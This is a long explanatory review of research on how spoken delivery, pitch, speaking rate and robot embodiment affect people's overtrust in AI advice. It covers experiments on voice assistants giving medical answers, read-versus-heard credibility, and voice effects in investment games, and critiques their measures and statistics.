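# How voice and robot embodiment affect overtrust in spoken AI advice

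## What does it mean to trust a spoken answer too much?

Overtrust in spoken AI advice means believing a talking machine, or acting on its advice, more than its accuracy warrants. Research on it draws on the psychology of voices, robotics, and older studies of how pilots, drivers and plant operators depend on automatic equipment. The pitch and pace of a voice, and sometimes a robot's body, can sway a listener's belief in an answer without carrying any information about whether it is right. More than 150 million people had used voice or dictation with ChatGPT by July 2026, according to Lü Qian (2026), in *OpenAI更新语音模型，C端交互体验向谷歌、豆包看齐*.

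In *Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants for Medical Information*, Bickmore, Trinh and colleagues (2018) gave 54 people written medical scenarios and asked them to decide what to do by questioning a voice assistant. One participant had to imagine taking Xanax, a sedative for anxiety, and wanting melatonin to get to sleep. The participant asked a Google smart speaker whether the two mix. The speaker read out a website passage saying that melatonin always interacts with Xanax and that both are sedatives, followed by a garbled clause about how they reduce anxiety when people take them together. The answer included no hedge or suggestion to ask a pharmacist. "Okay, I got an answer," the participant said. "I can take it together." An internist and a pharmacist judged that this decision could cause severe harm.

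Participants in the study named an action in 168 of 394 tasks. Of those actions, 49 could have caused harm, including 27 that could have caused death. These are worst-case ratings, and the researchers acknowledge that the scenarios were beyond the assistants of early 2018, so the figures are not error rates for a current system. Even with better software, we would still need to explain in what sense that participant trusted the speaker too much.

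### Trust, reliance, compliance

Most researchers start from John Lee and Katrina See's definition of trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021), a review of the field's methods, adds that certainty and control replace trust when uncertainty or risk is missing.

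Reliance means acting on advice. Compliance means doing what a system tells one to do, such as taking the exit a robot points to. Specialists in alarms use both words more narrowly. In *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, compliance is the share of the machine's warnings about a bag that the screener confirms, and reliance is the share of its all-clears that the screener accepts. Spoken advice is seldom just an alarm or an all-clear, so the broader meanings suit it better.

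How much people trust a machine often differs from how much they rely on it. Kohn and colleagues point out that a busy operator may leave a machine alone because they have no attention to spare, and that people fall back on their own judgement when risk is high. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) adds that people may rely on a system to save time or because they are curious about what it can do. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a paper on health questions, cites experimental evidence that a task's complexity and uncertainty affect how much people rely on an AI system but not how much they trust it. However, *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* cites work that found a strong link between stated trust and behaviour. It also cites an experiment with a question-answering bot in which the two differed so much that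 the researchers coined the phrase "trust reliance paradox".

Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach (2021), in *The Development of Overtrust*, define overtrust as trust that exceeds what the technology can do. They call trust calibrated when it matches the technology's ability, and distrust when it falls short. They also quote a definition based on risk, in which a person who overtrusts a robot underestimates the chance of a mistake, the loss a mistake would cause, or both. The Xanax participant could have made either error, by thinking the speaker was dependable or by thinking that a mix-up over two sleep-inducing drugs would hardly matter.

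A wrong answer does not by itself establish overtrust, because the listener may not rely on it. In 2021 a ten-year-old girl asked Amazon's Alexa for a challenge, and it told her to half-insert a phone charger into a socket and touch a penny to the exposed prongs. The advice could have killed someone, but nobody relied on it. The girl's mother shouted "No, Alexa, no!" and later wrote that her daughter was too smart to do it anyway, the BBC reported in *Alexa tells 10-year-old girl to touch live plug with penny*.

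A listener overtrusts an adviser by following it more often than its accuracy justifies, or by ignoring signs that would have distinguished its bad answers from its good ones. Following a wrong answer is therefore not enough to establish overtrust. If an adviser is right 95 times in 100 and the listener has no way to tell which five answers are wrong, a listener with perfectly calibrated trust will still follow those five.

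### Why a high rating is not enough

In the same medical study, participants rated their trust in each assistant from 1 to 7. The median was 6 for Siri, 4 for Google Assistant and 1 for Alexa. Siri also led to 27 of the 49 actions that could have caused harm, compared with 20 for Google Assistant and 2 for Alexa. These figures alone don't show that people overtrusted Siri.

But Siri, which ran on a tablet and displayed web pages, led people to a decision far more often, in 100 of its 129 tasks compared with 57 of 129 for Google Assistant. Of the actions people named, 27% were harmful with Siri and 35% with Google Assistant. (Alexa's 11 completed tasks are too few to compare.) So participants may have ranked Siri and Google Assistant correctly and still trusted both too much. We can't tell from the ratings, because a 6 on a seven-point scale doesn't correspond to any particular percentage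 of correct answers.

### What researchers measure

Rating scales remain the most common tool for measuring trust because they are cheap and fit almost any experiment. However, Kohn and colleagues report that ratings match behaviour only imperfectly, and that the most popular questionnaire in the field is biased towards positive answers. In voice research, listeners often rate how trustworthy a speaker sounds, which is a judgement about a person or machine rather than about any particular piece of advice.

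In investment games, researchers infer trust from how much money a participant sends to a partner, human or machine. The participant receives a sum and decides how much of it to send. The amount sent triples, and the partner can return some of it or keep it all. Maltezou-Papastylianou, Scherer and Paulmann (2025), in *How do voice acoustics affect the perceived trustworthiness of a speaker?*, list these games and rating scales as the two main approaches in their field. However, the games mostly test belief in the partner's goodwill, and a participant who thinks a partner is generous may still doubt that its advice is correct.

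The switching measure is closer to advice. People answer a question, receive the machine's answer, and may then revise their own. The switch fraction is the share of answers they change, and the agreement fraction is the share of final answers that match the machine's. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice, 20 of which used this procedure. They object that neither fraction shows whether switching improved people's answers. A person who agrees with a correct machine may have already known the answer.

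Schemmer and colleagues' method considers only cases where the person's first answer differs from the machine's. It measures how often people switch when they were wrong and the machine was right, and how often they keep their answer when they were right and the machine was wrong. An ideal listener scores 100% on both. A more persuasive voice could easily raise the first score and lower the second, which would look like a success in an experiment that reports only total switching.

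*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) tests the dangerous case, in which people can give up a correct answer for a wrong one. The final question for each of its 420 participants was one they had already answered correctly, with 95% confidence on average, and the assistant always took a wrong position on it. Any switch on that question is therefore reliance on bad advice. The drawback of all such designs is that they require a first answer, while people who ask a spoken assistant for help in an emergency usually do so because they don't have one.

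Experiments with robots don't need a first answer because they can record where people walk. In the best-known case, a 2016 study, people followed an emergency robot through a staged evacuation even after seeing it make mistakes. Walking towards the wrong door is hard to explain away as politeness on a questionnaire, but it doesn't show why people did it. Ullrich and colleagues, who treat the decision to use a system as a stand-in for trust, concede that one could argue endlessly about whether such behaviour shows trust or mere mindlessness.

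Records of ordinary use are a poor measure of overtrust. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) sorted 489,283 typed exchanges with chatbots by what the user wrote next. When the chatbot made a checkable claim or recommendation, 28.7% of replies asked for support or disputed it. For the remaining replies, the transcripts do not show what users believed, what they did afterward, or whether the answers were right.

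Many studies of voices and robots also involve deceiving participants. In a Wizard of Oz study, a hidden researcher operates all or part of a machine that participants believe is autonomous. This lets researchers test machines that do not exist yet and produce the same error at the same moment for every participant, which a real system rarely does. The method is less realistic, however, because a human operator understands mumbled questions and recovers smoothly from confusion. The machine may therefore seem more competent than anything a company could have sold at the time.

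### Pitch, pace and where a synthetic voice gets them

Prosody is the pitch, speed, loudness, rhythm and pauses of speech, as distinct from the words. Listeners hear the fundamental frequency, or F0, the rate at which the vocal folds vibrate, as pitch. Maltezou-Papastylianou and colleagues give an average speaking F0 of 100–120 hertz (vibrations per second) for men, 200–240 for women and about 300 for children. Individuals vary a good deal. *Voice analytics in the wild* gives ranges of 85–155 hertz for adult men and 165–255 for adult women.

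English speakers typically produce about 4 to 6 syllables per second, but the measured rate depends on whether pauses are counted. In *Language-independent talker-specificity in first-language and second-language speech production by bilingual talkers*, Spanish speakers reading a passage averaged 3.95 syllables per second with pauses included and 5.19 without. A voice can therefore sound faster because it articulates faster or because its pauses are shorter, and an experiment on "speaking rate" may have changed either.

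A human speaker's prosody comes from their body and state of mind, while a synthetic voice's comes from people's design choices or recordings. Developers can set it directly with the tags for pitch, rate and volume in W3C's web standard, *Speech Synthesis Markup Language (SSML) Version 1.1*. Neural systems introduced learned timing. *FabasedVC* (2025) describes how one of them, FastSpeech, predicts a duration for each speech sound, which gives explicit control over pace, while later models such as VALL-E pick up prosody from a sample recording without a separate component for it. An, Ma and Wang (2026) achieved finer control in *Character-Level Prosody Control for Mandarin Speech Synthesis* by training a voice built on a language model to follow markers for pitch, duration, energy and pauses on individual written characters.

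Voice assistants used to chain together three programs that turned speech into text, composed a reply and read it aloud. Lü explains that the user's tone was lost at the first step and that the voice could not laugh or express feeling. Newer models handle speech directly. ChatGPT's will slow down if the user asks, as Bonifacic reported in *ChatGPT's new voice mode will slow down if you tell it to* (2026), and OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* describes custom voices for outside developers and more control over how their products speak. A tag, a marker or a sample recording can make a voice sound confident, but none of them takes into account the probability that the answer is right.

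### A worked example

Suppose a company can ship its assistant with a plain voice or a confident one, and both say the same words. In this invented example, listeners follow the plain voice on 70% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, and the confident voice on 90% of its right answers and 70% of its wrong ones. When they ignore the advice and decide for themselves, they are right half the time.

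| Right answers out of 100 | Voice | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | Plain | 56 | 8 | 74 |
| 80 | Confident | 72 | 14 | 79 |
| 50 | Plain | 35 | 20 | 57.5 |
| 50 | Confident | 45 | 35 | 55 |

The 74 correct decisions are the sum of 56, 12 and 6. Listeners follow 56 of the 80 right answers and ignore 24, but get 12 of those 24 right on their own. They follow 8 of the 20 wrong answers and ignore 12, and get 6 of those 12 right on their own.

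With the more accurate system, the confident voice helps overall (79 correct decisions against 74), even though listeners follow more wrong answers (14 against 8). With the less accurate system, it leads to fewer correct decisions and more wrong answers followed. The two voices lead to the same number of correct decisions when 60 answers in 100 are right. The top and bottom halves of the table differ only in the system's accuracy. Listeners behave identically in both, and might well give identical trust ratings.

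The confident voice also makes listeners worse at telling right advice from wrong. They follow the plain voice 30 percentage points more often when it is right than when it is wrong, but the confident voice only 20 points more often.

Counting correct decisions also treats all mistakes as equal, but in safety matters some are worse than others. At 80 right answers, the confident voice prevents 8 mistakes among people who would have ignored good advice and adds 3 among people who now follow bad advice. Suppose each prevented mistake would have led to a bad night's sleep, and each added one leads to a dangerous combination of drugs. If one dangerous combination is as bad as three bad nights, the added harm equals nine bad nights and the prevented harm only eight, so the company should ship the plain voice.

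## Do people believe advice more when they hear it than when they read it?

Several experiments have found that people rate an answer as slightly more accurate or credible when they hear it than when they read it. But this advantage can disappear or reverse when people have to compare details.

### Adding a voice to a chatbot

Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2024), in *Believing Anthropomorphism*, had 2,165 US adults put 20 set questions to what looked like a chatbot. The answers were scripted. There were four questions each on medication, health, careers, travel and cooking, such as how hot to cook chicken and whether someone taking Tylenol should also take the drug Topamax. Half the participants only read the answers. The other half saw the same text and also heard a synthetic female voice read it out. Within each half, some participants got answers that began "Here's what I found" and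 others got answers that began "Here's what the system found".

After each answer, participants rated its accuracy on a four-point scale, said how risky it would be to rely on it if it were wrong, and said whether they would check it against other sources. At the end, they rated the system's overall trustworthiness. They also rated it on five scales, such as machine-like to human-like, whose ratings add up to an anthropomorphism score of at most 25.

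The voice raised the anthropomorphism score by about 0.7 points and led participants to rate the answers as more accurate. It had no detectable effect on overall trustworthiness, perceived risk or whether people said they would check the answers. The AI's use of "I" changed neither the anthropomorphism score nor the average accuracy rating.

Adding the voice had a modest effect on accuracy ratings. It raised the odds of a higher rating by about 22%, so someone with a 50% chance of calling an answer at least "mostly accurate" without the voice would have a 55% chance with it. Participants differed from one another much more, with a standard deviation between them about eight times the effect of the voice.

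Cohn and colleagues also report that the voice went with "reduced accuracy" for medication and career answers. This is easy to misread. In their statistical model the voice has an average effect of 0.10, and each subject area has an adjustment that adds to it or subtracts from it. The adjustments for medication and careers are negative, but neither is large enough to cancel the average effect. (The model codes the two groups as +1 and −1, so the gap between them is twice the figure in the third column.)

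| Subject | Adjustment | Effect of the voice | Rise in the odds of a higher accuracy rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medication | −0.05 | 0.05 | 11% |
| Careers | −0.03 | 0.07 | 15% |
| Travel | 0.00 | 0.10 | 22% |
| Health | +0.04 | 0.14 | 32% |
| Cooking | +0.04 | 0.14 | 32% |

Participants still rated medication answers as more accurate with the voice than without it, but the voice raised their ratings about half as much as usual.

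Even these differences may be less certain than they appear. The published standard error for the voice's effect on accuracy is 0.004, while those for the same participants' ratings of risk and checking are 0.03 and 0.04. If the true standard error is about 0.03, the average effect is still roughly three standard errors from zero and probably real. The standard errors for the medication and career adjustments also look too small. If they are 0.02, as in the risk ratings, the medication adjustment would be 2.5 standard errors from zero and the career adjustment only 1.5, which chance could easily explain.

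Participants rated medication as the riskiest subject and were most inclined to check those answers, so caution may have made them pay less attention to the voice. But they rated career answers as less risky than average, so caution can't explain both the medication and career adjustments unless the career one is noise.

Using the word "I" made medication answers seem more accurate and less risky, but made career answers seem less accurate and riskier. Cohn and colleagues suggest that "I" makes an answer full of drug details sound like it comes from an expert, and makes career advice sound like an opinion. They call the explanation for medication answers speculative.

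People who rated the system as more human-like also rated it as more trustworthy. We can't conclude much from this, because one of the five anthropomorphism scales runs from "incompetent" to "competent", and people tend to trust a system they think is competent.

### What ratings of scripted answers leave open

Participants in this experiment didn't choose the questions, need the answers or act on them, so they could easily say they would check an answer when they had no reason to. The researchers also didn't compare right answers with wrong ones, so the higher accuracy ratings can't show overtrust. The voice group had the text as well, so the experiment tests the effect of adding a voice to text, not of replacing reading with listening.

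In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025)
measured 308 people's reliance on correct and incorrect answers separately, which makes it possible to detect overtrust, although the answers were typed. Explanations made people rely more on both kinds of answer, while sources made them rely less on incorrect ones. A voice could, like an explanation, increase reliance on both, as the confident voice did in the invented example.

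In *Is Hearing Really Believing?*, Gaiser and Utz come closer to testing overtrust, because half of the answers they gave participants were false. They ran two experiments in Germany, with 399 and 398 participants. Each participant received six answers from a supposedly new search engine or smart speaker. One group read the answers as search results, and the other heard an artificial voice read the same words. The subjects included nosebleeds, e-cigarettes and what to do on meeting a wolf. One false answer was to feed the wolf. Participants rated each answer's credibility from 1 to 7.

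| Experiment | Answer | Read | Heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accurate | 5.79 | 5.79 |
| 1 | False | 5.16 | 5.48 |
| 2 | Accurate | 5.84 | 5.94 |
| 2 | False | 5.24 | 5.56 |

All of the voice's advantage in the first experiment, and most of it in the second, came from the false answers. Listeners still rated false answers as less credible than true ones, but the difference was about half as large as it was for readers in the first experiment and less than two-thirds as large in the second. This is what we would expect if hearing an answer makes its faults harder to notice. Cohn and colleagues advise designers to use a voice only when the system is likely to be right, and these results support that advice better than their own data do. However, readers also rated the false answers above 5 out of 7, so most of the misplaced belief occurred even without a voice.

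Gaiser and Utz varied the source too. In the first experiment, readers marked down an answer with no named source almost as much as one from a dubious website, while listeners rated it as highly as one from an official body. In the second experiment, neither group marked down the answer with no named source, so the difference did not replicate. Gaiser's later doctoral thesis concluded that people rarely question what smart speakers tell them, according to *Hearing is Believing?* (2026), a summary from her research institute, IWM.

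The comparison is flawed because one group thought it was using a search engine and the other a smart speaker, and people may have learned to be wary of search results in particular. Anderl, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT*, point to another possible explanation, that people find an answer more credible when it comes as part of a conversation. Utz offers one explanation based on conversation and another based on speech. In conversation we assume that what someone tells us is true, and people often treat computers as social partners. Spoken language is also harder to process because we can't go back over it to look for inconsistencies.

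### Voice and working AI systems

The answers in those experiments were scripted. Studies in which people talk with a working system are newer and much weaker.

Tessitore and colleagues had people complete story-based tasks with ChatGPT by text or by voice and then fill in a nine-item questionnaire. The voice group reported more general trust in technological systems (p = 0.019, a difference of 0.59 standard deviations). Those figures imply about 65 participants if the groups were the same size. The groups did not differ significantly in how truthful, useful or easy to use they found ChatGPT, or in how much they doubted its accuracy. The researchers conclude that trust depends more on the quality of the system than on whether people use text or voice.

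The data are too weak to support that conclusion. If the nine items are independent, there is a more than one-in-three chance that at least one will look significant by luck. The item that looked significant concerns technology in general, so it provides little evidence about belief in ChatGPT's answers. The null results are no stronger as evidence, because Gaiser and Utz's overall voice effect was about a quarter of a standard deviation, and a study of 65 people would detect an effect of that size only about one time in six.

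Shi and Xue (2026), in *Voice Modality, Engagement, and Trust Calibration in Human-AI Co-Creation*, report a pilot in which people worked with an AI system on tasks with strict rules. Voice significantly lowered the quality of what they produced. It also seemed to widen the gap between people's trust and the system's actual performance, and expertise seemed to protect against both effects. These last two findings were in the direction the researchers expected but did not reach significance. The abstract gives no sample size. Shi and Xue argue that voice feels so easy that people mistake the ease for careful thought. But people who use a voice assistant speak as well as listen, and the pilot's voice users gave their instructions in fragments. The poorer work could come entirely from speaking the requests rather than hearing the replies.

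*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) reports that spoken dialogues with a language model shifted the beliefs of 24 people more than control conversations did. These participants also saw a transcript, and the reported tests don't compare voice with text, so the arguments alone may explain the shift.

### Speech passes

Listeners have to remember what they heard, while readers can go back to a sentence or put two numbers side by side. Munz and Vicki Morwitz ran a series of experiments, with more than 4,000 participants in all, on how this affects people's judgements. Munz describes them in *When a Voice Guides Our Choice*.

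The experiments focused on information that means little without a comparison. "Brand new" is easy to interpret alone, but a dictionary's 20,000 entries are impressive only to someone who knows that a rival has 10,000. A spoken probability may pose a similar problem. In one experiment, participants learned how a multivitamin's ingredients compared with recommended levels. Readers quickly saw whether the vitamin exceeded or fell short of those levels. Listeners had more trouble keeping the details straight, and they rated good vitamins lower and bad ones higher than readers did.

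This affected choices as well. Participants tried to reorder a snack bar that was out of stock, and the seller offered a clearly better substitute, with larger bars, better nutrition and higher customer ratings. Most readers accepted it, but listeners were significantly less likely to. Phrases that made the comparison for listeners, such as "10 more grams of protein than your previous choice", helped.

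### New technologies sound safer

Geipel, Hadjichristidis and colleagues (2023) found a seemingly different result in *Language modality influences risk perception*. Across three experiments, 984 people read or heard the advantages and disadvantages of new technologies, such as vaccine strips, and rated each technology's risk and benefit from 1 to 9. Human speakers read the spoken versions in a neutral tone. To keep the speaker's personality from affecting the results, the researchers had both groups hear the speaker give the instructions and see the same photograph.

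Listeners saw less risk and more benefit than readers did. In the third experiment, listeners rated risk at 5.79, against 6.37 for readers, and benefit at 7.07, against 6.67. The first two experiments had smaller differences in the same direction. For nuclear power, pesticides and genetically modified food, which participants already knew about, listening made almost no difference (7.28 against 7.31 for risk, and 7.35 against 7.37 for benefit).

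Geipel and colleagues think that hearing about a technology makes people feel more positive about it, and that they judge its risks by that feeling. Listeners reported liking the new technologies more, and accounting for this reduced the effect of listening on their judgments of risk and benefit. The evidence for this mechanism is only moderate, because the researchers measured the feeling without manipulating it, and asking people how much they like a technology is similar to asking how beneficial they think it is.

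They also considered whether speech is easier to take in. If it were, listeners should have enjoyed the task more than readers, but they enjoyed it less. This result also counts against Shi and Xue's idea that ease explains the effect. Listeners may instead have paid less attention and so given the drawbacks less weight. They did feel less involved, but they were not consistently worse at recognising which risks and benefits the descriptions had mentioned.

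The restriction to unfamiliar subjects matters for advice because people tend to ask about things they don't know. Geipel and colleagues give the example of someone asking Alexa about a new medication.

### Do the results conflict?

Munz's listeners were lukewarm about good products, while Geipel's were keener on new technologies. A third set of experiments, on recommendations, seems closer to Geipel's result. In *Recommendation Modality Affects Choice* (Mariadassou, Bechler and Levav, 2019), 724 people chose among three options, one of them recommended. They followed spoken recommendations more often than handwritten ones, even though the spoken recommenders seemed less human to them. Mariadassou told Stanford's business school that people seem to feel a need to act on information that is about to disappear.

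Listeners could follow a recommendation by remembering only the name of the recommended option, but to accept Munz's better snack bar they had to remember several figures and compare them with the old bar's. Speech may therefore make people more likely to act on a bare recommendation and less able to use the reasons for it. Neither result is evidence of overtrust by itself, because no choice of beer was wrong, and the listeners who turned down the better snack bar relied on the advice too little.

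In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026), 94 people read or heard pairs of AI answers and rated each answer from 1 to 100. Answers scored about 6 points higher on average when heard than when read. But when listeners preferred one answer to the other, they rated the two only 27.9 points apart, compared with 41.7 for readers. The two groups agreed on the better answer for 53 of 100 prompts, which is close to chance.

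If hearing an answer slightly raises all ratings and also narrows the gap between good and bad answers, both effects raise the ratings of bad answers but oppose each other for good ones. That would explain why Gaiser and Utz's listeners gave higher ratings than readers mainly to false answers. It could also explain why Munz's listeners were less enthusiastic than readers about a good vitamin, provided that the narrowing was stronger than the overall rise.

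Broukhim and colleagues let people replay the recordings as often as they liked, so memory probably isn't the only reason for the narrower gap. The sound of the voice may also have mattered. In a follow-up, the most expressive voice, whose pitch varied almost twice as much as the original's, closed about 61% of the difference between listeners and readers. That result was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and the voice also differed from the original in its software, speaker and speaking rate, so any of these could be responsible.

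## How do speaking rate and pitch change trust?

Listeners often rate faster and higher-pitched voices as more trustworthy, but the effect is inconsistent, and most studies measure only ratings. In the few experiments where people decided what to do with money, changing the voice affected their choices only slightly or not at all.

Maltezou-Papastylianou and colleagues reviewed 24 studies of how the sound of a voice affects trust in the speaker. Fourteen used human speakers and ten used talking machines. The smallest had 30 listeners and the largest 2,538. In all the studies of human speakers, listeners judged the voice, usually by rating it from 1 to 7 or 1 to 9 after a short recording. Eight of the ten machine studies measured behaviour, such as how much money people invested, in addition to or instead of such judgements. Only six of the 24 studies defined trust explicitly. The machine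 studies typically used one or two voices, which makes it hard to separate the effect of pitch from that of a particular voice.

### Pitch on its own

The studies found conflicting results on whether a higher or lower voice inspires more trust. The table counts their results for average pitch and leaves out one study of pitch range and two that measured the pitch of the listener's replies instead of the machine's voice.

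| Voices | Studies | Favoured higher pitch | Favoured lower pitch | No clear effect | Depended on the situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 11 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Machine | 7 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The machine studies are less consistent than they look, because none of the four whose results favoured a higher pitch changed pitch alone. They compared an urgent recording with a calm one, an outgoing robot barista with a reserved one, amused speech with neutral speech, and the voices of 12 women. The two studies that changed only a machine's average pitch found no effect.

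*It's not what you say but how you say it* (Goodman and Mayhorn, 2023) comes close to testing spoken advice. It compared a male and a female synthetic voice at three pitches in a task about medication, and measured reliance as well as ratings. According to the review, pitch made no significant difference, though listeners preferred the female voice. With 47 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect, but Tolmeijer and colleagues also found no effect when 234 people listened to a voice assistant at different pitches.

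With human voices, the effect of pitch on trust can reverse depending on how researchers test it. McAleer, Todorov and Belin played 320 listeners 64 Scottish voices saying "hello", and the listeners rated men with naturally higher voices as more trustworthy. Tsantani and colleagues later made higher and lower versions of 33 of the same recordings and asked people which sounded more trustworthy. They tended to choose the lower one. A man with a naturally high voice may also sound younger or more cheerful, but shifting the pitch with software leaves most of those other qualities unchanged. Listeners also probably notice pitch more when they compare two versions that differ only in pitch than when they hear a single "hello".

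### Two theories of what listeners hear

According to John Ohala's "frequency code," a low voice suggests a large, dominant speaker, and a high voice suggests a small, harmless one. This is because larger bodies tend to have larger larynxes, which produce lower sounds.

O'Connor and Barclay raised or lowered the pitch of four men's voices and played the recordings to women. The women trusted the lower voices more when the words were friendly and the higher voices more when the words were antisocial, perhaps because a hostile man seems less threatening if he sounds smaller.

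The frequency code can also explain opposite findings about pitch. Researchers say that listeners prefer low voices in political speech because a low voice sounds authoritative, and that people invest more with high-voiced partners because a high voice sounds friendly. Both explanations could be right, but the theory predicts a result only if we know beforehand whether listeners want authority or friendliness.

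Under Carlos Gussenhoven's "effort code", listeners may take signs of effort to mean that a speaker is engaged and wants to help. Maltezou-Papastylianou and colleagues use this idea to explain why fast speakers seem competent and well informed. In the clearest example, Yokoyama and Daibo showed 466 young people in Japan a video of a woman speaking at either 330 or 510 syllables a minute, and the viewers found her more trustworthy at the faster speed. A smaller study in Singapore had a similar result, but a British study of candidates in student elections found no effect of speed.

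However, a speaker can also put effort into pronouncing each word slowly and carefully. Ilaria Torre and her co-authors described the same experiment in a 2016 paper and a 2023 paper. In the first, they used the effort code to explain why people trusted fast speech, and in the second, to explain why people trusted slow speech.

### Sounding competent or sounding kind

Some of the disagreement may arise because "trustworthy" covers two judgements, that the speaker knows the answer (competence) and that the speaker has good intentions (warmth). Researchers usually link fast speech to competence and high pitch to warmth, and which quality matters more to people may depend on what they need from the speaker.

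Maltezou-Papastylianou and colleagues therefore sorted their 24 studies by setting, and argue that the results make more sense this way. Emergencies are a special case, for which they favour an urgent voice. Their preferred voices for four other settings appear below, with the evidence for each.

| Setting | Preferred voice | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Public speaking | Lower, faster | Two of three studies for pitch, and two of three for speed |
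| Customer service | Higher, faster, louder | Mainly one study that changed all three together |
| Financial services | Higher, faster | Two studies with investment tasks, only one of which examined speed |
| Health advice | Lower, slower, softer | No significant effect in either of two studies |

This evidence only weakly supports design advice. No setting except first impressions has more than four studies, so one unusual experiment can determine which voice seems best.

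The recommendation for health is the weakest, and it matters most for overtrust. It depends on Goodman and Mayhorn's experiment and one by Maxim, Zalake and Lok, in which 165 people met a virtual woman who promoted mental wellness. Her outgoing voice had a base pitch of 140 hertz and a speed of 216 words a minute, while her reserved voice was quieter, at 84 hertz and 184 words a minute. Trust did not differ significantly between the two voices, though there was a trend in favour of the reserved one. The reviewers acknowledge this in their discussion but still advise health services to adopt a lower, slower and softer voice. In a later paper they cite the same experiment as evidence that people seem to favour such voices in healthcare.

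The reserved voice wasn't slow, either. If English words average about one and a half syllables, its 184 words a minute is 4.6 syllables a second, which is within the normal range.

### Investing with a voice

Torre's investment games provide the most detailed evidence about choices. *The irrepressible influence of vocal stereotypes on trust* (Torre, White and colleagues, 2023) describes the main one, in which 83 British people each played 20 rounds with each of four simulated partners. In each round, the player heard the partner say a sentence, then decided how much of a notional £8 to invest. The amount invested was tripled. Generous partners returned between 120% and 240% of the original investment, and mean ones between 0% and 120%.

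The voices belonged to 12 women in their early twenties. Three had a Plymouth accent, three a London accent, three a Birmingham accent, and three the standard southern accent that British people associate with higher social class.

| Accent | Invested with generous partners | Invested with mean partners | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard southern | £6.29 | £2.72 | £4.55 |
| Plymouth | £6.01 | £2.41 | £4.17 |
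| London | £5.98 | £2.45 | £4.26 |
| Birmingham | £6.29 | £2.09 | £4.14 |

The partner's behaviour mattered about ten times as much as her accent. Players invested £3.74 more per round with generous partners than with mean ones, but only about 36p more with southern speakers than with the others. Surprisingly, the accent effect did not fade over 20 rounds, even though players saw after each one exactly how much their partner had returned.

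Players' investments with mean partners come close to a behavioural measure of overtrust. At the middle of their range, mean partners returned 60p for every pound invested, so the sensible choice was to invest nothing. Players invested 63p more per round with a mean southern partner than with a mean Birmingham one, which would lose them about 25p at that rate of return. As in other investment games, though, the misplaced trust is in a partner's generosity rather than in the accuracy of an answer.

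After the games, players rated other speakers with the same accents. They rated the southern accent highest and the Birmingham accent lowest. These ratings matched how they had treated mean partners but not generous ones, because they had invested just as much with generous Birmingham partners as with generous southern ones.

### Does fast or slow speech attract more money?

Torre and colleagues report in the abstract of their 2023 paper that a relatively slow articulation rate (speaking speed excluding pauses) increases trust. But the reviewers cite an earlier paper, *Behavioural mediation of prosodic cues to implicit judgements of trustworthiness* (Torre, White and Goslin, 2016), as evidence that people trust faster speech more.

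The doctoral thesis *The impact of voice on trust attributions* (Torre, 2017) reprints the 2016 paper. Both papers evidently use the same data, since the players' ages and home regions match, the 12 speakers are the same, and the average investments agree to within 3p. The papers reach different conclusions about speed because of one woman.

| Analysis | Speakers | Higher pitch | Faster articulation |
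|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 paper | 12 | More invested (p = 0.015) | More invested (p = 0.063) |
| 2023 paper, everyone | 12 | More invested (p < 0.05) | No separate effect |
| 2023 paper, one speaker removed | 11 | No effect | Less invested (p < 0.05) |

One of the Birmingham speakers talked far more slowly than the others and had the lowest voice. With so few speakers, one outlier can skew the trend. When the researchers excluded her, the apparent benefit of high pitch disappeared and a benefit of slow speech emerged among the remaining 11.

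Torre and colleagues suggest that both results are right because people trust slower speakers more up to a point, then less when the speech becomes very slow. This is plausible, but all the evidence that very slow speech reduces trust comes from a single speaker, who differed from the others in pitch and no doubt in other ways.

The result for slow speech is also uncertain. It only just reached significance, in an exploratory analysis that tested four features of the voice. The statistical model also did not account for differences between individual speakers, so the apparent effect of slowness could have come from players liking a slow speaker for some other reason. In the thesis, Torre writes in the chapter's discussion that slower speech went with higher investment, but in its conclusion that faster speech did.

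The 2016 experiment doesn't support the review's recommendation that financial assistants speak faster. Its result for speed was not statistically significant, and it reversed when the researchers left out one voice.

Torre next ran a better test by changing the speed of the same voice. Torre used software to raise or lower the pitch of one man's and one woman's recordings by up to about 15%, and to speed them up or slow them down. The slow versions ran at about 4.0 syllables a second and the fast ones at 4.4 to 4.6. This time 120 students played, 100 of them women.

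Players invested more with the high-pitched versions (p < 0.001) and with the slow ones (p = 0.022). Pitch affected investments from the first round, before players knew anything about their partner. Slow speech increased investments only in the second half of the game, and only when the voice was also high. In a follow-up analysis, pitch affected investments with mean partners but not with generous ones, so players seem to have invested extra money with the higher voice mainly when they were likely to lose it. That pattern narrowly missed significance in the main analysis (p = 0.053), and with only two speakers we can't be confident it would hold for other voices.

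Yokoyama and Daibo's study is the best evidence that slower speech can increase trust as measured by choices, but it tested a narrow range of speeds. Its "slow" Japanese speaker produced 5.5 syllables a second and its "fast" one 8.5. Japanese syllables tend to be short, so we can't compare these numbers directly with English ones. Instructions to speak faster or slower are not useful without a starting speed.

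### A more trustworthy voice, the same investment

In *The influence of perceived vocal traits on trusting behaviours in an economic game*, Knight, Lavan and colleagues (2021) tested whether a voice that listeners rate more highly also changes their behaviour. They recorded a man saying short phrases such as "Hello, it's me" in a cheerful tone and a neutral one. His pitch averaged 160 hertz in the cheerful tone and 117 hertz in the neutral one. In a pilot study, listeners rated the cheerful voice 5.29 out of 7 for trustworthiness and the neutral voice 4.17.

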